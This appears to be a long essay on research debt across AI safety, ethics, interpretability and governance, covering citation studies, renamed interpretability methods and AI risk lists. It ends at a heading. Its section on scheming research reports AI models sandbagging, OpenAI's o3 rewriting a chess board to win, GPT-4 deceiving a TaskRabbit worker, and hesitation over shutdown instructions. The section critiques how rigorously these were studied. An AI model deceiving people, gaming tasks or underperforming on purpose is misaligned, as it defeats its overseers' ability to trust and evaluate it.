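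Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the fields can deal with their differences. Researchers can attack the other field, avoid discussing the differences, share venues but keep working separately, or map their disagreements openly while working together on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last option. They warn that separate agendas can lead researchers in one field to rediscover the other's ideas without citing them, but they don't count how often this happens.

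The overlap also appears in natural language processing. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read 790 titles and abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and found 497 papers on alignment. At least 281 of them, or 57%, had a sociotechnical focus, meaning they considered social as well as technical questions. Many of these papers could go on either side of a two-way labelling scheme.

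### Whether the field is big enough to get stuck

Even a field that has not split can become worse at taking in new ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers judge each new paper by its relation to work they already know, and attention is spread across too many new ideas for any of them to become established. This is a version of what Olah and Carter call noise.

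Chu and Evans measured the year-to-year correlation in the ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers, where 1 would mean the order did not change. They estimated a correlation of 0.25 for subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for subjects with 100,000. They also looked for disruptive papers, which later researchers tend to cite without citing the work that came before. In subjects with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers were disruptive by this measure. The share fell to 27% at 10,000 papers and 13% at 100,000.

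Subjects usually grow as they age, so age could explain some of this. Chu and Evans controlled for subject and year in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, and found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A stable list also doesn't prove that a subject has stalled. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that the subject has kept advancing.

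AI safety is in the lower half of this range, though its position depends on which count is used. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences. It found 101 safety papers in 2023, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Silva and Oduro's count for 2025, 1,282, is of the same order of magnitude. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI in a little over five years.

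The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition of AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. In the newer figures on ETO's *AI safety* page, American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall, or more than 9,000 a year. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters of safety research. Roytburg and Miller count both as ethics, so much of the supposed divide lies inside a single field under ETO's definition.

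If AI safety produces about 1,000 papers a year, Chu and Evans's results suggest that its most cited papers should still change rank often. At 9,000 they should do so less, but the ranking would still be far from fixed. However, safety researchers also have to find safety papers among those on AI in general, and the three conferences in the LessWrong count accepted 12,249 papers in 2025. If researchers try to keep up with machine learning as a whole, the size of that field may matter more than the size of AI safety. Chu and Evans did not study specialisms within their 241 subjects, so their results don't show which field's size is the right one to use.

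A slow-changing canon would help people who write tutorials, since their work would stay current longer. But newcomers would lose out if tutorials and syllabuses covered the famous papers and omitted better recent ones.

The LessWrong count also points to another possible divide, between dedicated safety organisations and researchers outside them. Of 954 safety papers from 2026, 150 had a link to any of the safety organisations, training programmes or funders on a prepared list, compared with five out of nine in 2019. Even though the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, most new safety papers clearly come from people outside these organisations. These people have fewer personal contacts there, so they probably depend more on written explanations. The post leaves it to future research to find out whether they read and cite the dedicated organisations' work.

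### Specialisation, disagreement or debt

Even a deep divide between safety and ethics might not be a sign of research debt. Researchers can't read everything, so it makes sense for them to skip the work least useful to them. Someone who audits hiring software, for example, may gain little from a paper on scheming, however clear it is.

The two groups also have real disagreements. Roytburg and Miller describe an objection from the ethics side, that focusing on speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming. An objection from the engineering side is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to turn into changes to a model. A researcher can understand either objection and still reject it, so clearer writing wouldn't necessarily lead to more joint papers.

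Roytburg and Miller think the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields share so many themes. But sharing a theme can itself lead people with different values to disagree about it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* accepts that some disagreements can't be resolved and sets them aside to focus on shared problems. The interviews in *Studying People to Study AI* fit the idea of research debt better, because they point to limited access more than to disagreement.

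One way to tell research debt from specialisation is to check whether a field has missed something it could have used. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, tried this with two fields that build tools for scoring AI-generated text. A reward model provides the scores developers use to train a language model, while an evaluation metric provides scores for judging its output. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words typical of each field, such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, and the fields had developed different terms for the same methods.

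He then ran a three-year-old translation metric on a benchmark for reward models, whose creators had found that models struggled with the harder translations and called for more sophisticated methods. For translations into Chinese, the old metric picked the better one 86% of the time, against 80% for the stronger of two much larger language models. For translations into German, it was about level with the best model, at 68% to 69%. It did much worse on translations into English, with 59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. A second test measured whether a summary was faithful to its source. A specialised metric beat several general language models, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same collection.

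These two tests are small, and their results are mixed. Still, the people building the benchmark could have used the older metric as a baseline, and a reader from the other field would probably have suggested it. That is better evidence that the divide does harm than a low citation rate, which could also mean that neither field needed the other. Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge completely. A reward model often has to reflect one company's policies, and a measure becomes less trustworthy once developers have trained a model to score well on it.

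A similar test would be possible for safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that check whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups of people fairly. If a method from one field improved results on the other field's half of the benchmark, that would be evidence that the other field had been missing something useful. If each field's methods helped only with its own half, specialisation would be the more likely explanation for the divide.

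## Case studies of repeated and renamed work in interpretability

Gehrmann's translation metric suggests that researchers can miss a useful tool because it belongs to another field. Critics of interpretability research in AI safety go further and say that safety researchers have rebuilt existing tools and renamed old ideas. Interpretability is a good place to check this claim because several communities study the insides of neural networks, and one can compare their methods in detail.

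Some work that looks like duplication is useful. Replication deliberately repeats a study to see whether its result holds, and a field needs some of it. Rediscovery wastes the time that the earlier work would have saved. Any independent confirmation it gives is weaker than a replication's, because nobody designed the two studies to be comparable. Renaming an idea takes almost no effort, but later readers who search for one term miss the work written under the other. Reframing presents a known idea in a new way, and is worth the extra vocabulary if it lets people do something they couldn't do before.

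Rediscovery is sometimes reasonable, because searching the literature takes time. Suppose a method takes 12 weeks to develop and a thorough search takes one. The search saves time on average only if it has more than a 1 in 12 chance of finding a version the researcher can use. Unfamiliar terminology lowers that chance, so renaming makes rediscovery more likely.

The cases below can't show how common duplication is, because critics picked them for looking like duplication. A researcher who found the earlier work, used it and cited it wouldn't appear on such a list. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours the repeated work took in any of these cases.

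### Superposition and entanglement

In 2023, a critic on the AI Alignment Forum listed several ideas that AI safety's interpretability researchers had supposedly reinvented or renamed. The most detailed example concerns neurons, the simple units of a neural network. A network would be easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one thing, such as dogs, but many respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described such neurons in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. They also used the term "superposition", which now usually means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons.

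Two neurons can represent three features. For example, feature A could set the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). We can test for a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adding the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so A is easy to identify. But the second neuron responds to both B and C, so nobody could tell what it is for by looking at it alone.

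The older term is "entanglement", which Bengio and colleagues used in 2012 for representations that mix several properties across neurons. For example, one neuron might record an object's size plus its brightness, and another its size minus its brightness. Researchers who work on disentanglement try to train networks in which each neuron responds to only one property.

According to the critic, two groups were working on the same problem under different names, and "entanglement" was the much more standard term when Olah and colleagues chose theirs. Arora and colleagues had already used similar terms in 2016, when they called words with several meanings polysemous and described those words' numerical representations as being in superposition. In 1989, Thorpe had studied how to represent more concepts than there are dimensions, under the name "distributed coding".

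"Renaming" is only partly right, as the two examples show. In the first, size and brightness could each have their own neuron, and adding the two activations is enough to recover the size. In the second, three features can't each have their own neuron because there are only two neurons. Polysemanticity and entanglement describe much the same symptom, but superposition is a specific explanation of it. The closest earlier idea to superposition is Thorpe's distributed coding.

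The critic thought that Olah and colleagues had probably known about the entanglement literature, so this was not a rediscovery in the usual sense, and acknowledged that later work from the same group discussed that literature much more thoroughly. Olah had also co-written *Research Debt*, which criticizes bad abstractions and notation, so even someone who had thought hard about the problem could be accused of adding to it.

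A clearer candidate for repeated work is the softmax linear unit, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make networks easier to interpret. It makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that fewer are strongly active at once. Competition was already a known remedy for entanglement, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used a form of it. The critic thought Elhage and colleagues made their technique look newer than it was by saying little about this earlier work. However, AlexNet's designers used competition to improve accuracy, not to make neurons easier to interpret.

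One commenter defended the use of different terms, arguing that groups within a research community often think about the same thing in different ways and that starting from scratch can help a field move forward. The commenter thought the critic should have to show harm, for instance by naming a result that someone had claimed as new after someone else had published it. People who work on the same topic rarely do exactly the same technical work. The superposition case doesn't clearly meet the commenter's standard. The critic did report being confused and limited by the different terms, which is evidence of harm, though from only one person.

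### Contrast-consistent search and probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, for instance to predict whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Ordinary probing needs labelled examples. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find out whether a language model's activations reveal which statements are true, without telling the probe any of the answers. They took yes-or-no questions and recorded the activations for each question with "yes" attached and with "no" attached. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, *p*(yes) and *p*(no), while making this quantity as small as possible:

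(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second is small when either probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. The second term is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Burns and colleagues called their method "contrast-consistent search" and described it as unsupervised. One critic preferred to call it "contrastive probing" and "self-supervised", because it relies on pairing true statements with false ones, but conceded that these were nitpicks. The critic's more serious complaint was that they used the word "probe" without discussing the probing literature, where Hoyt and colleagues had already worked without ordinary labels in 2021.

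The critic did not claim that anyone had published the same formula before, so this is a case of renaming and missing citations, and the method itself may well have been new. But readers who learn the method under its new name could miss earlier findings about how probes go wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research on language models, recall that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Anyone who knew this would try a new probe on an untrained network before trusting the result.

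### Explanations as programs

The critic's broadest charge concerns how researchers reverse-engineer part of a network, which is to guess the algorithm it runs and then test the guess. Guessing resembles program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that meets a specification. Computer scientists have long known that this search quickly becomes difficult. With ten instructions to choose from, there are ten billion possible programs of ten steps. The critic thought this should have warned interpretability researchers that working by hand would not take them beyond simple tasks, and could have led them to existing automated methods, such as extracting decision trees from networks.

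Several readers thought the comparison was stretched. One said that mechanistic interpretability might require program synthesis, but that this was far from obvious and "reinventing" was far too strong a word. Another pointed out that mechanistic researchers had long compared their work to reverse-engineering compiled software, and that one of them had consulted an expert in it. The critic replied that the researchers had borrowed an analogy but no methods.

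If the critic is right, researchers missed an opportunity, but they did not repeat earlier work. The opportunity may have been small, because the critic accepted that the existing methods had not scaled to many practical problems either.

Another of the critic's comparisons has a similar weakness. The critic treats detecting deception by an AI model as almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to be triggered later by a cue. A commenter objected that deception depends on how a model reasons and may not make it behave very differently from usual. In any case, the critic said that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans.

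### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Commenters added a case with a more exact overlap. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that one part of it holds the sum of the first two. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it again on the same numbers, but replaces that part's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6, where the first two add up to 9. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change to 9 + 3 = 12.

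Atticus Geiger and his collaborators at Stanford have published work since 2020 on tests like this, based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a more complicated one. In 2022, the safety organisation Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, which also swaps activations between runs, but only where the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. In the example, a researcher could take activations from a run on 2, 1 and 6, where the first two numbers also add up to 3, and check that the output is still 6.

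A commenter on the critic's post suggested that causal scrubbing was another rediscovery. A member of the causal scrubbing team said that the team had been quite familiar with Geiger's work and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their post.

Other people then had to work out how the methods were related. One researcher, who was developing a third approach, listed four differences between the methods but saw them all as ways of implementing the same idea. Another pointed out that a newer paper from Geiger's group had removed most of those differences. The first researcher later decided that the swaps differed more than they had seemed to.

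Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) concluded in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that the three lines of work had developed mostly independently, and that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. For example, causal scrubbing always accepts a hypothesis that treats every detail of the network as important, because such a hypothesis leaves nothing the method is allowed to swap. Jenner thought the exact algorithms were largely historical accidents, and that researchers could just as well combine their parts in other ways.

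Some of the time spent on this comparison was useful, because the disagreements between the methods raised questions about what it means to explain a network's behaviour that might have gone unnoticed with only one method. But a citation and a paragraph on the differences in Redwood's original post would have saved readers some of that time. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) brought causal scrubbing and several other methods into a single theory more than two years after the post.

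### Two communities and a word with four meanings

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how such overlaps became likely. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were publishing detailed analyses of neural networks. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and the field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020. By then they had studied individual neurons, trained probes and examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on other parts of a text.

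Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, for research on image models. At the time, most interpretability work in computer vision relied on saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Olah wanted to distinguish his approach from these methods, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new and important within computer vision. The research moved in 2021 to language models, where it continued work that already had its own community.

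Earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues added to that work by describing induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern such as "ABABA". Some attention heads find an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever followed it, so the model can predict "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe say that discoveries like this excited researchers in language processing, who did not see them as mere repetition.

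Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, and they had often joined out of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many language-processing researchers didn't know this community existed, so clearer posts would not have helped them. The newcomers may have taken these researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

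By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could identify four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability".

| Meaning | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model to explain its outputs | Correlations between activations and inputs |
| Broad technical | Any research describing a model's internals | Tests that look only at inputs and outputs |
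| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | The same methods when other researchers use them |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Nothing within interpretability |

The narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic" causes the most trouble for someone searching the literature, because it depends on who wrote a paper. In a popular 2022 guide, the mechanistic researcher Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition and said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. The community has also returned to a form of saliency, although Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency methods.

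Nanda's guide also miscredits a technique. Replacing activations with those from another run, as in the addition example, is often called activation patching. Nanda attributed it to a 2022 paper, but Geiger and colleagues and Vig and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper that uses it as non-mechanistic. A wrong credit does little harm by itself, since readers still learn the method, but it does more harm if they look no further back and miss what earlier users found.

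Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular tutorials and guides often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer could finish all of it without reading any work from the subject's first five years, or realising that anything was missing. Some newcomers will write the next tutorials and leave out the same work, so a syllabus can pass on research debt even while it saves readers time.

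Old work is not always worth reading. Much of the early language research examined recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time and have largely been replaced by transformers, the design behind today's language models. A commenter on interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey's 2025 forum post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* raised a similar problem with a 2013 neuroscience paper. The commenter thought the main reason nobody had used the paper's method on other artificial networks was that it works only for recurrent systems.

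In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a new paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who quote him, say this work included direct precedents and improved baselines. Researchers who miss a better baseline may compare their method with weaker alternatives and overestimate their progress.

### Contact between the communities since 2024

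Many language-processing researchers now call their work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to demand from students and funders. They think the shared label has not fully united the language-processing and mechanistic communities, but they report that language-processing researchers often speak at mechanistic meetings and that mechanistic researchers have begun to submit to general machine-learning conferences. In 2024, mechanistic researchers still tended to avoid specialised language-processing venues.

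Contact continued in 2025, when researchers at AI companies, safety organisations and universities jointly wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In August, the interpretability company Goodfire and Anthropic were preparing a meeting for academic and industry researchers. In a discussion paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that everyone in the field was used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Potts is one of Geiger's co-authors at Stanford, so the meeting also brought in people from the causal abstraction work.

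*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, proposes using established linguistic rules of sound, word structure and syntax to decide which hypotheses to test. Without such constraints, researchers can try so many ways of matching activations to concepts that some will fit by chance. This reframing would be useful if the borrowed rules led to explanations that held up on new data.

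In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argued that mechanistic interpretability already had a shared framework for its research. A reader asked why researchers outside the self-described mechanistic community were still mostly ignored, and said that mechanistic methods kept failing in ways the wider literature had already discussed.

Interpretability researchers may also be changing direction before they have learned their field's history. Transformer reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic work. Some researchers now favour "pragmatic interpretability", working towards measurable goals instead of trying to understand a model's internals for their own sake. That idea also has precursors in explainable machine learning, so its supporters could repeat or rename earlier work if they read only papers from 2025 onwards.

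Joint papers and meetings show that some people in the two communities talk to each other. A better test would be whether ordinary papers from each community now cite the other more often, and whether new tutorials begin with earlier work, but nobody seems to have measured either.

### Repeating another field's mistakes

A field can also repeat another field's errors without repeating its results. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), argues that this is happening in research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that their developers don't want. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

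The early results were exciting. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But researchers tended to write down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange, with no grammar. After Terrace published these findings, funding for the research collapsed.

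Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of scheming, where they say researchers often rely on anecdotes, leave out control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their findings in exaggerated terms. In one widely told story, for instance, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a visual puzzle for it. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

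In a study of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers told a model to answer incorrectly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model could simply have been following instructions, which is much less worrying than hiding its abilities for its own ends. They also ask whether the cover story makes some findings sound worse than they are. For example, a model may waver when it has conflicting instructions about whether to shut down, but it might do the same with conflicting information about which dessert to recommend.

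They don't apply every criticism to every study. In the study of cheating at chess, they accept the claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but they object to the definition of hacking, which also included unexpected moves that might just have been bad. They say scheming is possible in principle, and that they want better evidence because the risk is serious. Their review covers work published up to mid-2025, so it can't settle what later models do.

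A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that future studies should be more rigorous, but he thought the need for controls depends on an experiment's purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, whereas one clear violation is enough to refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. He also suggested that the early ape-language researchers may have been closer to the truth than Summerfield and colleagues allow, which would make the lesson of that history less simple.

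The similarities don't prove that research debt caused the errors. Control conditions are a basic part of experimental design, so leaving them out doesn't show that researchers were unaware of the ape studies. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest that people who worry about dangerous AI may be biased toward reading too much into signs of it, and that a close-knit community may not correct them. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they discuss had been formally peer reviewed. A psychologist reviewing one of them could have asked for a control condition, even without a better history of ape-language research to draw on.

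The sharpest disagreement was over whether to say that a model "pretends" or "understands" when a simpler description would fit. Summerfield and colleagues object to such language. They compare a model to an actor, whose behaviour on stage tells us little about the actor's own beliefs. The researcher replied that people interact with a model's usual assistant character, so it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and desires. He also thought that avoiding such language would make the papers vastly harder for lay readers, with almost no scientific benefit. In Olah and Carter's terms, familiar words reduce readers' interpretive labour. But if Summerfield and colleagues are right, readers save some of that labour by assuming more than the experiment has shown.

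## Definitions, risk lists and reviews in AI governance

Word choice can matter even more in AI governance than in research on scheming, because some words end up in laws and determine which systems a rule covers. Governance research contains little hard mathematics, so newcomers can read most of it without special training. But different groups define the same term differently and publish overlapping lists of AI risks, and readers have to work out for themselves how these fit together.

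Most of the evidence on this comes from documents, which show the words and categories people chose, but not how much time readers lose to confusion or whether someone who wrote a new list had read the earlier ones.

### Sixty-nine terms for advanced AI

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Maas took them from academic papers, technical reports, white papers and public forums, and kept outdated and disputed terms because readers may need to know where a concept came from. He doesn't give search terms or rules for choosing sources, so the collection isn't a systematic review and its count shouldn't be read as an estimate of how many definitions exist.

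Maas lists more than 20 definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), some of which barely differ. Two of them define AGI, in almost the same words, as a system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Another requires the system to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that did well on tests but couldn't do a job might meet the first two definitions and fail the third. Readers have to study the definitions closely to find out which ones are near-copies that they can safely ignore.

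Definitions vary partly because people need them for different purposes. Engineers want to know what they are trying to build, social scientists want to study its effects, and regulators want to tell a company whether a rule applies to it. One definition of "transformative AI" is AI that causes a change comparable to the industrial revolution. A historian could use that definition, but a regulator might not be able to apply it until the change had happened.

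Terms like this can cause problems when they enter a law. "Frontier model", for example, has at least four definitions. One covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. Another sets the threshold 50 times lower, at 2 × 10²⁴. A third covers models whose abilities exceed those of the most advanced existing models. A fourth covers highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities, such as designing chemical weapons. The table applies these four definitions to three invented models.

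| Invented model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 2 × 10²⁴ operations | Better than existing models | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, mediocre and harmless | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Efficient: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the best so far, harmless | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small: 10²⁴ operations, slightly behind the best, can design chemical weapons | No | No | No | Yes |

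Each definition covers a different set of models, and only the fourth covers the one that can design chemical weapons. Under the third definition, the efficient model would stop being a frontier model as soon as somebody released a better one, even though the model itself had not changed. Maas points out that people could still reuse such a model, or combine it with other tools, in ways that cause serious harm.

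The fourth definition is harder to apply than one based on computation. A developer can work out how much computation a model will need before training it, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. Dangerous abilities are closer to what regulators care about, but someone has to design tests that reliably find them. Maas thinks definitions based on risk are the most promising for regulation, but says many of them need more work. Even if all four were explained clearly, lawmakers would still have to choose between certainty for developers and a closer match to the danger.

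The vocabulary is also growing. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, keeps a glossary for its members that has grown from 61 concepts in 2023 to more than 100, according to its *101 AI governance key terms for 2025*. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because new technology needs new names. Maas's companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, finds a similar lack of clarity about the field's research programmes, so newcomers may struggle to learn what governance researchers are working on as well as what their words mean.

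### A database of risk lists

Lists of AI risks have multiplied too. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to collect them in one database, which they maintain from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They searched Scopus and seven preprint servers in April 2024, and also followed up references and asked experts for suggestions, for a total of 17,288 records.

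Software ranked the titles and abstracts by likely relevance, so the team could stop after screening 7,945 of them. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Since then, experts and users have suggested another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and apply to more than one sector or location. The team excluded non-English documents and those about a single type of risk.

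The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository held over 700 risks, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The March 2026 version holds 1,725. Some entries overlap because the team copied each document's categories and subcategories in the original wording, so "privacy risks" is one entry and a model leaking sensitive information is another. If ten documents list the same risk, it can appear ten times, so the total will rise with every new list even if nobody has thought of a new risk. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine new documents added about 200 entries.

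To make the entries comparable, Slattery and colleagues sorted them into 24 subdomains, such as cyberattacks, environmental harm and overreliance on AI. They started from an existing classification of risks from language models and changed it until the other entries fit. The documents cover eight subdomains on average, with a range from one to 20.

They also found people using one word for different risks. "Privacy" can refer to the risk that a model will reveal personal information from its training data, or to the risk of government surveillance. A company could fix the first without addressing the second. This is a worse problem for readers than two words for the same thing, because an unfamiliar word prompts them to look it up.

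### Duplication, gaps or different purposes

If 74 documents each cover eight of the 24 subdomains, the average subdomain appears in about two dozen documents, which implies a lot of repetition. A document can leave out two thirds of the risks and still mostly repeat what others have said, because writers tend to choose the same topics. For example, more than three quarters of the documents discuss socioeconomic and environmental harms, while only two documents discuss the welfare and rights of AI systems.

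Slattery and colleagues hope the database will reduce this duplication, but the coverage figures alone can't show how much of it is wasteful. Thirteen of the documents are about large language models and four are about AGI, so their writers probably worry about different things. Several lists may also include the same risk because several groups need to know about it, just as many safety manuals explain what to do in a fire.

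The sorting method probably makes coverage look lower than it is, because Slattery and colleagues placed each entry only in the subdomain that fitted it best. For example, AI-generated disinformation is both misinformation and a malicious use of AI, but a document that mentioned it would count as covering only one of those subdomains. The number of subdomains is also a matter of judgement, and fewer, broader ones would give higher coverage. One person sorted each entry, with discussion where necessary, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort them the same way.

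A gap matters most when someone treats a partial list as complete. A company that checked its product only against a typical document would miss 16 subdomains. But an omission can be deliberate. Someone who leaves out AI welfare may have overlooked it, or may think that AI systems have no welfare to protect. Similarly, only 13% of the entries concern risks that arise before a system's release, compared with 62% for those that arise afterwards. Slattery and colleagues say the right balance would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, which the database doesn't record.

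One way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether the people who wrote a new list knew about the old ones. Sometimes they clearly did. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) cites a review by Uuk and colleagues that divides systemic risks from AI into 13 categories. Uuk and Slattery worked on both that review and the database, so this was not a rediscovery. The review had a narrower subject, and they wrote a separate list for it. Readers still have to reconcile one more classification with the others, so even well-informed researchers can add to a field's research debt.

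The shared database has had some use. According to its website, the MIT AI Risk Repository has been cited more than 360 times, although a paper may cite it only to support the claim that AI has many risks. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) uses shared categories more directly. For this project, the MIT researchers worked with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to classify over 1,000 governance documents by the risks, industries and stages of development they address. A policymaker could use such a map to look for rules on a particular risk without reading every document.

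### A synthesis commissioned by governments

Policymakers also need to know how strong the evidence for each risk is, which a list doesn't show. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments asked for a regular scientific assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It covers the capabilities of general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, the risks they pose and how people can manage those risks.

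The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write the draft. It then goes to a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide administrative staff.

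Governments can comment through the experts they nominate, but they have no veto. The writers consider all the feedback and have full discretion over the text, so they can finish without countries negotiating each sentence. The disadvantage is that nominating an expert doesn't commit a government to the conclusions. A disclaimer says the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or the chair.

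On disputed questions, the writers usually set out the competing views. For example, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The writers use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to describe the future of AI up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress. They also list the gaps in the evidence, and they make no specific policy recommendations. A minister can therefore learn what experts disagree about without having to accept one side's policies, but has to look elsewhere for advice on what to do.

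Keeping a synthesis like this up to date is difficult. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition takes another year, the evidence in this one will be more than a year old by then. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. Anyone still relying on the older figure would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of at least three. The second edition opens with a summary of developments since the first, so returning readers don't have to compare the two.

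The second edition is also narrower. The first covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but after a consultation the writers decided to concentrate on risks that arise from the most capable systems. They say this complements other assessments, such as the work of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The chapter on risks now has eight sections, from cyberattacks to effects on the labour market. This division of labour is deliberate, although the coverage would look poor against a full list of AI risks. It will work only if policymakers read the other assessments too.

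There is more evidence that governments supported the project than that they used its findings. They asked for it and nominated experts, and Britain also provided staff. In forewords to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, calls it an essential tool for policymakers, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, says it is intended to help people shape national strategies. Neither names a decision that the first edition changed. Stronger evidence would be a law or strategy that cites a particular finding as the reason for a choice, ideally with a record of what officials had planned before they read it.

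### A map for researchers

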